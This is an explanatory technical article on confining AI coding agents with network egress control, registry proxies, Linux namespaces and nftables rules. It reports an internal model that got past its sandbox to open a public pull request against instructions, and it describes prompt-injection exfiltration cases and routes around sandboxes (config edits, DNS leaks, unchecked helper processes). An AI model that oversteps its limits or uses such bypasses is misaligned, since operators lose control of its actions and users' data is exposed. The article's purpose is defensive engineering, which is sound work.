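# Network egress control and policy-checked package installation as a sandbox boundary for AI agents

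## Why an agent's network access needs a limit

Network egress control limits which outside servers the programs in a computing environment may contact. "Egress" means outbound traffic. Companies have long used these controls on their servers and office networks, and they now use them for AI agents too. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Coding agents usually have a shell as one of their tools, so they can run almost any command a person could type, including commands that open network connections or install software.

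Operators therefore run such agents in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits what the processes inside it can read, change and contact. One design for the network side of a sandbox sends all egress through a policy point, a component outside the sandbox that allows or refuses each request, and provides software packages only through a registry proxy. A registry is a public service that distributes packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The proxy sits between the sandbox and the registries and controls which packages and versions reach the sandbox.

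Consider a coding agent with an ordinary job. A test in a Python project fails because the code needs a library that nobody has installed. The agent reads the error message, works out which library is missing, installs it with pip (Python's standard installer) and runs the test again. For this it has to contact three outside parties:

- the API of its language model, since the model usually runs on the provider's computers and each turn of the loop sends a request there;
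- a code host such as GitHub, to fetch the project and push the fix;
- a registry, to download the library.

The lists in use are much longer than that one. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the cloud version of the coding agent Codex, describes a preset allow list (a list of permitted destinations) of about 70 domains for downloading common dependencies. The agent with the failing test would use perhaps three of them: github.com, pypi.org and pythonhosted.org.

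### What happens when a program contacts a server

When pip downloads the library, it goes through four steps, and an operator can exert some control at each of them.

pip begins with a name, pypi.org, but networks deliver data to numeric IP addresses. The operating system asks a resolver, a server that answers such queries, for the address that belongs to the name. The worldwide system that holds the answers is the Domain Name System, or DNS. A resolver that doesn't know the answer passes the question on, and it may end up at a server that the domain's owner controls. This has an awkward consequence. The owner of a domain can read the queries for names under it, so a name lookup can carry a small message out of the sandbox even if no connection ever follows.

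Next, the machine opens a connection to the IP address on a numbered port. The port number identifies which service on the receiving machine the traffic is for, and encrypted web traffic normally uses port 443. A simple firewall allows or blocks connections by address and port. Its rules are coarse because large hosting companies put many unrelated websites behind the same address.

The two sides then set up encryption using TLS (Transport Layer Security). The server presents a certificate from an authority that pip already trusts, confirming that the server may use the name pypi.org, and both sides agree on keys. Machines along the way can't read the data that follows, but they can still see how much there is, the address and usually the server's name, which the client sends unencrypted at the start.

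pip then sends an HTTP request inside the encrypted connection. The request has a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something), a path that identifies the item, headers with details such as login tokens, and sometimes a body of data. pip sends one GET request for the list of the library's releases and another for the file itself, which PyPI serves from pythonhosted.org. OpenAI lets operators restrict Codex to GET and two similar methods. This makes it harder to send data out, but a program can still put data in a GET request's path or headers.

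A proxy is a server that makes requests on another program's behalf. pip connects to the proxy and sends the name of the server it needs to reach. The proxy then either refuses the request or looks up the name, opens its own connection and relays the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, the proxy can ordinarily read only the server's name and port. Most programs will use a proxy if configured to, but the setting doesn't stop them from connecting directly, so a proxy works as a boundary only if the sandbox has no other route to the network.

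### Injected instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish between them. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them against its user's interest. The usual aim is exfiltration, sending data out of the sandbox to someone who should not have it.

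In an example from OpenAI, a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue whose description contains a script disguised as part of a bug report. Codex runs the script, which sends the project's latest commit to a stranger's server. The agent with the failing test could encounter a similar script in the library's README, which it might well open for installation instructions.

How often this works depends heavily on the model and the attack. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, in 480 runs on web pages with planted instructions. The model sent data to the attacker's address in 88% of runs where it fetched the page directly and 89% where a redirect led it there. It never did so in 120 runs on harmless pages, but those pages gave it no reason to contact that address. Results from such a small model are a poor guide to how the strongest agents behave.

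According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the security firm Forever found a planted file on a customer's computer that told Codex, a commercial coding agent, to install a malicious package. In the firm's tests, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers found Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, much harder to fool. They wrote a different file to divert its requests from Anthropic's model to their own server, which worked about half the time. Those requests carry the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. Forever has a commercial interest in the problem, and its staff built and tuned the attacks. The success rates also don't measure how often agents encounter such files. But even a far lower rate would be a serious risk for an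 agent that processes text from strangers all day.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) argues against relying on better instructions to the model, or on a filter that looks for secrets in outgoing data, to solve this. A model told not to disclose secrets may still do so if the attacker words the request as part of the task, and a filter can miss a secret that the model has encoded. A rule about destinations doesn't depend on detecting the attacker's wording or the secret, because it checks only where the data would go. The paper concedes that this protection makes the agent less useful when the task needs open destinations, and a coding agent's task often does.

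### Malicious packages

An agent can also bring in hostile code while doing exactly what its user wants. Many packages contain an install script, which runs during installation, before anyone has called the package. In 2026 attackers altered Mistral AI's npm packages so that such a script started a credential stealer, as reported in The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). The technique is common. Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments* (2026) summarises a study by Sonatype, a software supply chain company, which counted more than 450,000 new malicious open-source components in 2025 and found that many kinds of them ran code at install time.

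Python packages have another way to run code before a program imports them, which matters for the agent with the failing test. In March 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM, a Python library typically installed 15 to 20 million times a week, that collected credentials and sent them to a remote server. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the bad versions were quarantined 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload, by which time users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI describes the malware as running on install, but the software developer Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installation was enough for only one of the two versions, which contained a file that Python processes automatically. The other took effect only when a program imported the affected part of the library.

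The same kind of file turned up in November 2026 in two releases of Microsoft's official agent-framework package. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that the code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the package. The framework still worked normally. An agent that installed it to fix a test would have triggered the stealer by rerunning the test, and then seen the test pass. A ban on install scripts would not have helped, because the file was not strictly an install script.

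Both Python attacks needed something to steal and somewhere to send it. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that teams should install from an internal mirror of approved versions, delete build environments after each job, use credentials that expire within an hour and block outbound connections to anything not on an approved list. He has a commercial interest in this advice, but it fits the case, because the stealer sent everything it collected to one outside address in one request. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the model's API, the code host and a registry would have blocked that request.

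Egress control might not have fully stopped the data theft in the Mistral AI attack. The main channel was a domain belonging to a privacy-focused messaging service, which companies seldom block, so a deny list (a list of refused destinations) would probably have missed it, while an allow list would have blocked it. But The Hacker News also reports that, as a fallback, the malware used stolen GitHub tokens to save the data to repositories on GitHub, which a coding agent's allow list nearly always includes. Egress control reduces the number of places stolen data can go, but the remaining places need their own controls.

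The timing of the limit matters too. OpenAI turns internet access off by default while Codex works, but the setup scripts that run first have full access. If a setup script installs a malicious library, the library's code runs while it still has internet access.

### Agents that exceed their scope

An agent can misuse its network access even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model told to post its results only to Slack got past its sandbox's restrictions and opened a public pull request on GitHub. The incident shows that an instruction can't replace a boundary, and that the boundary has to withstand an agent that keeps trying to get past it.

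OpenAI says earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit such a restriction, but this one often continued. If this is a trend, some sandboxes have looked secure mainly because the agents inside them gave up early. The agent with the failing test has a similar motive on a small scale. If the registry proxy blocks the library, the agent may report this to its user, or it may look for another copy on some website as another way to finish the task.

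### Why files and network need limits together

Network limits do little good if the agent can change files that programs outside the sandbox will use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, argues that a sandbox must restrict both network and file access. If an attacker took control of an agent with unrestricted network access, the agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines. An agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and get network access that way.

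An agent with only its network access limited can escape the sandbox by changing a file whose commands another program runs automatically. A shell, for instance, reads a start-up file in the user's home directory each time it opens. If the agent can write to that file, its commands will run later as the user, outside the sandbox, with whatever network access the user has. File limits alone fail because the agent needs to read the project to work on it. The project may contain secrets or valuable source code, and an open network puts those at risk even if the agent can't read anything else.

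Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read and write in the current working directory and blocks changes to files elsewhere. Network traffic can leave only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the domain and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure measures convenience, but it has some bearing on safety because people who face constant prompts tend to approve them without reading. Anthropic overstates the protection when it describes a successful prompt injection as "fully isolated", since an injected agent can still damage the project it is working on and misuse any server it is allowed to contact.

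NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that tests systems by attacking them, reaches much the same position. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls as mandatory:

- block network access except to known-good locations;
- block file writes outside the agent's workspace;
- block writes to configuration files wherever they are, including inside the workspace.

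It recommends egress control because this prevents an attacker without further exploits from exfiltrating data or setting up a remote shell, a connection through which an outsider types commands on the machine. It also recommends restricting DNS to trusted resolvers, which addresses the leak through name lookups. The rule on configuration files exists because agents' settings can define commands that run outside the sandbox. The Codex attack that Forever tested worked this way. According to Help Net Security, the agent first changed its own settings, and every later session on the computer then ran the attacker's command.

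The agent with the failing test runs in a sandbox that has no direct route to the internet, so programs inside it can't connect to arbitrary addresses. The only path out leads to the policy point, which runs where the agent can't alter it and denies by default whatever the operator has not explicitly permitted. It allows requests to the model's API, the code host and the registry proxy. When pip requests the library, the registry proxy checks the package and version against its rules, including how long ago the version was published, before returning the file. The agent then installs the library and runs the test again without ever connecting to PyPI.

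## Rules that hold whatever the agent does

The sandbox around the agent with the failing test would block a connection to a stranger's server even if an attacker had completely fooled the agent. Engineers worked out what this kind of blocking requires decades before language models existed, because shared computers posed the same problem.

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer at the same time. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for making this safe. The panel worried most about users who could write and run their own programs, since a hostile user could change the operating system and switch off its security controls. Anderson notes in the second volume that systems of the time offered some protection against accidents but almost none against deliberate attacks.

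An agent with a shell is much like that user. It writes and runs programs, and the operator can't know beforehand what every program will do. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) build on this comparison by treating the language model as an untrusted user and the software that runs it as the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what each program may use.

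### The reference monitor

The Air Force's work led to the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a program to use a resource. It has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked, so no program can reach the resource by a path that avoids the check.
- It is tamper-proof, so the programs it checks can't change it or its rules.
- It is small enough to verify, so people can examine and test all of it.

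In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) stated the first requirement as a general design principle called complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. For a sandbox's network, "every access" includes the name lookup before a connection, the new connection that follows a redirect, and any network access that a program started by pip makes on its own.

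The component needs to be small because testing can't show that it is secure. The Air Force study describes "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system to find its flaws. Every team the panel knew of had succeeded, but Anderson points out that a failed attempt wouldn't have shown that a system was secure, only that nobody knew whether it was. An operator therefore needs a component simple enough to check by reading it and reasoning about it. However, a policy point that inspects requests in more detail needs more code, which makes it harder to check.

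Enforcement is independent of the agent if a component outside the agent's control checks every attempt, and the agent's output can change what it requests but not the rule that decides whether to allow it. The component's small size gives the operator a reason to believe that both conditions hold.

### The argument for enforcement outside the agent

The case for building a sandbox this way rests on four premises:

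1. An agent with a shell can do anything that the operating system allows its process (the running program) to do.
2. Rules that the agent reads are part of its input, and it can disregard them.
3. If a component that the agent can't alter enforces a rule, the rule holds whatever the model outputs.
4. Such a rule protects something only if the component covers every path to it.

If all four are true, written instructions alone aren't enough, and an operator who needs a dependable limit should put it outside the agent and on every path.

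The first premise holds even if an operator restricts the agent's commands. The software around the model could permit only pip and pytest, the usual tool for running Python tests. But pytest executes whatever code the test files contain, and a coding agent can edit those files, so permission to run the tests is in effect permission to run any Python program. A model's lack of skill to do damage also offers little protection, because some of the code in its process comes from other people. The credential stealer in LiteLLM ran with the installing user's permissions, and it would have run with the agent's if an agent had installed it.

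A more serious objection to the second premise is that good models now follow their rules nearly all the time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* cites a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which single prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. With 100 attempts, each adapted to earlier results, the figure rose to between 5% and 6%. Those are good results, but an attacker who plants text in a popular library's README gets many attempts without extra effort.

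A model's resistance to planted text also doesn't help when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. It concludes that only network and file restrictions could have prevented the loss, because the request contained nothing unusual for the model's own defences to detect.

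Written rules are still worth having, because a model that nearly always follows them will seldom test the boundary, but they can't be the boundary themselves. Pirch and colleagues describe the security guidance in agents' instruction files as suggestions that later text can override. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, calls prompts advisory and contrasts them with virtual machines and filtered network access, whose limits no prompt can lift. Winninger's experiment measured how well a small model found backdoors in Python code, so it doesn't test that contrast, and the network filter in the proposed system is an untested prototype.

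"Whatever the model outputs" in the third premise sounds too strong, because the agent's requests are outputs too, and one of them might trigger a bug in the component that checks them. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in 1975 that even systems designed for security had flaws that opened ways around the controls, and that no known method could rule out such flaws in a large system. The premise is therefore only as reliable as the component. The case for relying on the component is that people can read, test and repair a small program with one fixed job, but have no equivalent way to establish how a language model will respond to every possible text. Across its products, Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up while a proxy it had written itself failed, which is a reason to prefer mature components.

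A rule that holds whatever the agent does also holds when the agent has a good reason to break it. If the registry proxy refuses a harmless library by mistake, the agent can't override the refusal, and any test that needs the library keeps failing until a person changes the rule. The policy point also enforces rules as written, so if an operator adds the wrong domain to the allow list, it will let traffic through to that domain every time.

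The fourth premise doesn't defeat the argument, because complete mediation requires a check on every path, and a checked path can still be open. A useful coding agent has to contact its model's API and push code to GitHub, and either connection can carry data out. A sandbox can leave both open and still meet the condition. If it permits three destinations and leaves no path unchecked, the operator can promise that the agent contacts nobody else, but not that no data leaves.

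A single unchecked path matters more with an agent than with ordinary malware. The stealer in Microsoft's agent-framework package sent everything to one address, so even an incomplete control might have stopped it. An agent that keeps trying after a refusal, as OpenAI's internal model did, is more likely to find the unchecked path.

### Five controls put to the test

Operators use many controls that look superficially similar. The definition distinguishes them by who can alter each control and which paths bypass it.

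A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the user's request. Suppose it tells the agent with the failing test to install packages only from the company's registry proxy. If the network also allows connections to PyPI and the agent runs pip with its default settings, pip installs the library from PyPI despite the instruction. The instruction is still useful in a sandbox that blocks PyPI, because the agent knows where to look and doesn't waste time on attempts that will fail.

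Many agents have a tool for reading web pages, and its code can compare each address with an allow list before it connects. The tool runs this check regardless of what the agent says. But an agent that also has a shell can fetch the page with a line of Python, which bypasses the check.

If the agent has no shell, the same check can become a real limit. *Execution authority*, the software company Grida's rules for its own agents, sets two conditions for this. The host program must convert the address to a standard form, and it must compare every hop of the connection with a pre-existing permission, because a permitted page can redirect to a forbidden one.

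Where the check runs also matters. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and three similar agents. In all four, the rules on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who subverted that code could also disable the rules, and a URL check in the same place would have the same weakness. The study doesn't cover coding agents, which Pirch and colleagues expect to have more tightly controlled designs.

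The third control is a proxy set by an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read when they start. Many programs, including pip, look for a variable such as HTTP_PROXY and send their web traffic to the address it contains. Like any proxy setting, the variable doesn't stop a program from connecting directly, so an operator who sees the agent's pip downloads in the proxy's log may wrongly conclude that the network is under control.

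The proxy variable provides connectivity, a way to reach permitted servers, but not containment, which requires that there be no other route. An operator can test for containment by clearing the variable inside the sandbox and trying to connect, and the proxy's features don't affect the result. If the connection succeeds, the proxy was only advisory. If it fails because the sandbox has no other route, the proxy is part of an enforced boundary.

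#### Human approval

With human approval, a connection to an unfamiliar server waits until a person allows it. Part of this arrangement works whatever the agent does. In Claude Code, the proxy outside the sandbox holds the connection and asks the user, so the agent can't carry on without an answer. But the agent can influence the answer, either by giving a plausible reason for the request or by making so many requests that the user stops reading them.

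People respond less to a signal the more often it recurs, which psychologists call habituation. Anthropic calls the effect approval fatigue when it happens with permission prompts. It noticed the problem within weeks of releasing Claude Code, and its usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless and deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that users approved, which Anthropic doesn't report.

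Claude Code's sandbox limits what commands can reach, so fewer of them need approval, and permission prompts fell by 84%. The reduction removes most of the repetition that causes habituation, but the figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Anthropic found that experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Supervising this way may be sensible for catching an agent that goes off course over several minutes, but it won't catch an upload that takes a fraction of a second.

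Saltzer and Schroeder called a rule of this kind a "prescript". It allows for human judgment before an access, which seems to discourage abuse rather than prevent it. Approval works best for rare decisions that the person understands, such as whether to add a domain to the allow list before the run begins. Halfway through a task, the user of the agent with the failing test might see only that some program wants to contact an unfamiliar host, which is little basis for a decision, and in an unattended run there is nobody to ask.

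Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces the person with a classifier, a model that judges each action. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. If an agent made five such attempts and the misses were independent, at least one would get through about 61% of the time. In its documentation, Anthropic accordingly treats the classifier as a control on individual actions and recommends an isolation boundary around it.

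#### Helper processes outside the sandbox

A sandbox may confine the shell perfectly and leave other parts of the agent free. Anthropic's documentation explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, while three other things run directly on the user's computer:

- the tools for reading and editing files;
- hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session;
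- MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra tools.

If one of those MCP servers fetches web pages, the agent can pass it an address, and the server will connect with the user's network access. The request bypasses the policy point. Anderson's panel had foreseen the general problem and said that controls had to cover the operating system's actions on a user's behalf as well as the user's own. Anthropic advises putting the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary, and considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended runs.

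A helper may also be able to lift the restrictions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, at first avoided this by running the entire agent inside a virtual machine, so that no component could grant an exception.

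Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine, because the whole product had been unusable when the machine failed to start. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, since the machine still limits file and network access for any code the agent runs. It also moved local MCP servers outside the machine and left administrators to decide which ones to allow. The machine's network limits no longer cover those servers, so an administrator who enables one has to judge what it can contact.

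The policy point runs outside the sandbox and checks each request against the operator's rules before it acts. Any other helper outside the sandbox is also part of the boundary if it does the same for everything it can do. A helper that carries out requests without checking them gives the agent a way around the boundary.

### A scale for the strength of a control

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open framework for comparing sandboxes published in March 2026, turns several of these distinctions into scores. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including files, network and credentials, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. Its scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the levels as follows.

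| Score | Name | Meaning | Network example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing restricts the process | Full network access |
| 1 | Cooperative | The process can avoid the control or switch it off | Proxy set by environment variable |
| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate program applies the control; the process can't avoid it from inside, but the operator can reconfigure it | Decrypting proxy that receives all traffic through firewall redirection |
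| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel applies the control, and not even the operator can weaken it during the session | Kernel filter on addresses and ports |
| 4 | Structural | The resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox | No network interface |

The proxy variable gets a 1 no matter how sophisticated the proxy is. Human approval gets no score because the person makes the decision and the sandbox enforces nothing. System prompts fall outside the framework because they influence an agent's choices without limiting what it can do.

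A stronger control isn't always more suitable. A sandbox without a network interface scores 4 for strength, but the agent with the failing test couldn't download its library there. The taxonomy therefore scores granularity, or how fine the control is, separately, on a scale of 0 to 3. A kernel filter that can check only addresses and ports scores 3 for strength and 2 for granularity. A proxy that decrypts and inspects requests scores 3 for both if the kernel forces all traffic through it.

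The distinction between levels 2 and 3 has limited use because it depends partly on whether the operator can change the rules during a session. That doesn't weaken the rules against the agent as long as the agent can't change them. The guide also applies the distinction inconsistently. It lists iptables, Linux's standard firewall tool, as an example of level 3, although an administrator can change iptables rules at any time.

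*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* also has a rule that limits any control with an escape hatch, a built-in way to bypass it, to a score of 1. Yet it gives Claude Code's network layer a 3, which is hard to reconcile with a process that can run commands outside the sandbox.

The scores also need checking against real systems. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* (2026), an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, notes that nearly all of them come from reading documentation. Coder has a commercial interest here too, but the taxonomy's guide makes the same point and calls such scores preliminary. Working from public disclosures, the article gives a 2 to the network boundary that OpenAI's agents got past in July 2026. A score describes the type of control and can't guarantee that the control's code has no flaws.

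According to TechRadar, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. E2B, a cloud service that runs each sandbox in a small virtual machine, scores 4 for files and 2 for the network. It scores only 1 for credentials because it supplies them as environment variables that the agent can read, so it does not meet the requirement.

The taxonomy's remedy is to combine products and take the highest score in each layer. Adding Warden, a policy tool that scores 2 for credentials, would raise E2B's combined score to the threshold. Complete mediation suggests also checking whether the agent can bypass Warden. If the secrets stay in E2B's environment variables, the agent can still read them there, and the combined score is wrong.

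## Leaving the sandbox only one way out

Programs on an ordinary computer have many paths to the network, including IPv4, IPv6, several protocols, the local network and any service already running on the machine. Starting the agent in an environment with no network and adding one exit is safer than closing these paths one at a time, because missing a single path is enough to break the boundary.

On Linux, the usual starting point is a network namespace, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own network setup. According to the Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)*, this setup includes separate interfaces, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers. An interface is a connection point such as a network card, and the kernel uses a routing table to choose the interface for each destination.

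Jeandel (2023), in *Sandboxed network interfaces using (unprivileged) unshare*, creates a new network namespace with a single command and finds only the loopback interface, which programs in the same namespace use to contact each other. Loopback is off at first. If the agent with the failing test ran pip here, pip couldn't look up pypi.org, and a connection to a numeric address would fail at once because the namespace has no routes.

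Jeandel's command works without administrator rights. The new shell appears to run as root, Linux's administrator account, but it controls only the namespace's own network. It can turn on loopback but can't take over the network card of the host, the machine that runs the sandbox.

The limit also covers programs the agent starts indirectly. By default a process inherits its network namespace from its parent (*ip-netns(8) v7 man page*), so if the agent runs pip and pip runs an install script, the script has no network access either. A process with full administrator rights on the host could switch to a different namespace, which is one reason to run the agent as an ordinary user.

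### Adding one exit

The agent still needs to reach its model, code host and packages. Operators commonly add an exit in one of three ways, each leading to a policy point outside the namespace.

#### A relay through a Unix socket

A Unix socket is a channel between programs on the same machine. It usually appears as a file, and a program that can open the file can use the channel even from a different network namespace. This makes it a convenient way to pass traffic out of a sandbox that has no network.

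Claude Code works this way on Linux. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* names the two programs involved: bubblewrap, which creates the sandbox, and socat, which relays traffic to a proxy outside it. OpenAI's Codex has a similar arrangement, and a published copy of its *linux sandbox* code describes both halves of the relay. With such a relay, pip's request takes this route:

1. pip reads its proxy setting, which contains a port on the sandbox's own loopback interface.
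2. A relay listening on that port copies the data into a Unix socket.
3. A second relay, outside the sandbox, copies the data from the socket to the proxy.
4. The proxy checks the requested domain and, if the operator permits it, makes the connection.

A program that ignores the proxy setting can't reach the outside network, because the namespace still has no route out. Codex also fails closed, stopping the run if it can't find a valid proxy to connect the relay to.

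Any other Unix socket the sandbox can open is another way out. Anthropic gives the example of Docker, a program that runs containers, whose socket effectively gives access to the whole host. Claude Code has a filter that stops commands from using Unix sockets, but the filter is optional, and the user may have to install it. Codex applies a similar filter whenever it routes traffic through the proxy.

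#### A virtual cable

A veth pair is a virtual network cable with an interface at each end. Packets that enter one end come out of the other. The operator creates the pair on the host and moves one end into the namespace. *network namespaces part one* (2020) demonstrates the move with one command, after which the moved end disappears from the host's list of interfaces.

Programs in the namespace now have an ordinary network connection to the host. The connection can carry any protocol, which makes it more flexible than a socket relay but also means it needs firewall rules. Without them, the agent could contact every service on the host's network addresses and, if the host forwards packets, other machines.

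#### A network stack outside the kernel

The network stack, the code that turns packets into connections, is normally part of the kernel. An ordinary program can do the same job, and an operator can add policy checks to that program.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this design for the sandboxes in which the company trained Beam. Each sandbox has a component that receives all its packets and assembles them into connections, using code from gVisor, a system for isolating containers. If the policy allows a connection, the component opens a new one on the sandbox's behalf instead of forwarding the sandbox's packets. Otherwise, it drops or rejects the attempt as a normal network would.

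This allows finer decisions than a basic firewall. The component can take into account which names the sandbox looked up before connecting, and it can send package registry requests to an internal mirror. Allowed traffic then goes to a shared egress service with the sandbox's identity, so the logs record which sandbox made each request. However, this puts more code in the boundary, which makes it harder to verify by reading than a relay or a few firewall rules.

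### A worked example

The following commands build a veth pair for the agent with the failing test. The proxy listens on the host at 10.201.0.1, port 3128, the same values Winninger uses. The commands all need root on the host.

```
# Create the namespace and a cable, then move one end inside
ip netns add agent
ip link add veth-host type veth peer name veth-agent
ip link set veth-agent netns agent

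# Give each end an address and switch it on
ip addr add 10.201.0.1/30 dev veth-host
ip link set veth-host up
ip -n agent addr add 10.201.0.2/30 dev veth-agent
ip -n agent link set veth-agent up
ip -n agent link set lo up
```

The "/30" gives the agent's side a route over the cable only to this network, which has two usable addresses. The commands add no default route, which is the entry a computer uses for all other destinations. The agent can therefore send packets only to the host.

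That still leaves the host's own services exposed, and someone might later add a route by mistake. The firewall deals with both problems. Linux's current firewall system, nftables, keeps its rules in chains attached to "hooks", which are points on a packet's path through the kernel. Packets addressed to the host pass through the input hook, and packets the host would forward to other machines pass through the forward hook.

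```
table inet agent_fence {
  chain input {
    type filter hook input priority 0; policy accept;
    # The agent may contact the proxy
    iifname "veth-host" ip daddr 10.201.0.1 tcp dport 3128 accept
    # It may contact nothing else on the host
    iifname "veth-host" reject
  }
  chain forward {
    type filter hook forward priority 0; policy accept;
    # The host passes none of the agent's packets to other machines
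    iifname "veth-host" reject
  }
}
```

The word "inet" makes the table apply to both IPv4 and IPv6. The default policy is "accept" because the same hooks handle the host's other traffic, but the rules deny packets from the agent's cable by default. They use "reject", which returns an error immediately, because "drop" would discard the packet silently and the agent might wait minutes for a reply.

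The operator then starts the agent inside the namespace as an ordinary user, here called coder:

```
ip netns exec agent runuser -u coder -- \
  env HTTPS_PROXY=http://10.201.0.1:3128 run-agent
```

When pip requests the missing library from the proxy, its packets match the first rule and get through. If a script in the library tries to contact a stranger's server directly, it fails because the namespace has no route there. If the script tries to reach a database on the host at 10.201.0.1, port 5432, the packets arrive, but the second rule rejects them. Clearing the proxy setting changes none of these outcomes, so the sandbox passes the test for containment.

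#### Rules for a user instead of a namespace

A firewall can also select traffic by the user account that sent it. Winninger does this for agents that need the computer's graphics card, which run in a container. The agent has its own account, number 1001, and the rules apply at the output hook, where packets from the host's own programs leave:

```
chain output {
  type filter hook output priority 0; policy accept;
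  meta skuid 1001 ip daddr 10.201.0.1 tcp dport 3128 accept
  meta skuid 1001 reject
}
```

This needs no virtual cable, and it works even if the agent becomes root within its container, because the agent's processes still run as account 1001 on the host. But if the agent's programs run directly on the host, they share the host's loopback interface. A test that starts a small web server and connects to it through loopback would fail under these rules. Allowing all loopback traffic would fix the test but also expose every local service on the host to the agent. A separate namespace avoids the problem because it has its own loopback interface.

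A user rule also misses any connection that a helper process makes for the agent under a different account.

#### When a blocked range contains the proxy

Winninger's full design has three nftables tables. One is always active and blocks the agent's account from private network addresses, including all those that begin with 10. The other two apply during a session and allow the container or virtual machine to connect only to the proxy. The permanent table is a sensible precaution because it stops the agent from contacting other machines on the local network even if the session's rules fail to load.

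But the proxy's address, 10.201.0.1, is inside a blocked range. In nftables, an "accept" ends processing only in its own chain, and any other chain on the same hook can still refuse the packet. A session rule that accepts traffic to the proxy therefore can't override the permanent block.

Winninger's start-up script handles this by adding a narrow exception for the proxy to the host's main output chain, and a second script removes it after the session. It isn't clear that this works as described. If the permanent block sits in a separate chain, as its separate table suggests, an exception in the main chain has the same weakness as the session rule. The reliable place for it is directly above the block, in the same chain:

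```
# First the exception, then the private ranges
meta skuid 1001 ip daddr 10.201.0.1 tcp dport 3128 accept
meta skuid 1001 ip daddr { 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12,
    192.168.0.0/16, 169.254.0.0/16, 100.64.0.0/10 } drop
```

The exception should name both the address and the port. An exception for all addresses beginning with 10.201 would also stop the error, but it would open every other service in that part of the network.

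### What the rules have to cover

simedw, in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, describes how a production system arrived at similar rules after simpler attempts had left gaps. The first attempt set only proxy variables, and the second used a Docker network without a default route. Its experience and Winninger's design suggest a list of things to check:

- **IPv6.** Many machines use IPv4 and IPv6 side by side, and a rule about IPv4 addresses doesn't match IPv6 traffic. simedw's system switches IPv6 off for the sandbox. In the worked example, the "reject" rules name no address and so apply to both.
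- **Private address ranges.** These belong to machines on the same office or home network, such as routers and internal databases, which often trust local connections. Winninger also blocks the ranges of a private VPN.
- **Cloud metadata addresses.** On Amazon's cloud, a program can request 169.254.169.254 and may receive temporary credentials for the machine it runs on. An agent that got these could do whatever the machine's role permits in the cloud account.
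- **The host's own services.** A rule at the forward hook doesn't affect packets addressed to the host itself, so these need a rule at the input hook.
- **Neighbours.** On a shared Docker network, the agent can contact other containers, as well as any other port that the proxy's container has open.
- **Other protocols.** Web traffic through an ordinary proxy needs only TCP, but UDP and ICMP (the protocol behind "ping") can carry data too. simedw's system drops both.
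- **Child processes.** A namespace covers them automatically. A control built into the agent's own tools does not.

An operator who permits one address and port and rejects everything else has already covered most of this list. The list matters more when an operator blocks known dangers one by one, but it is useful for testing either kind of ruleset.

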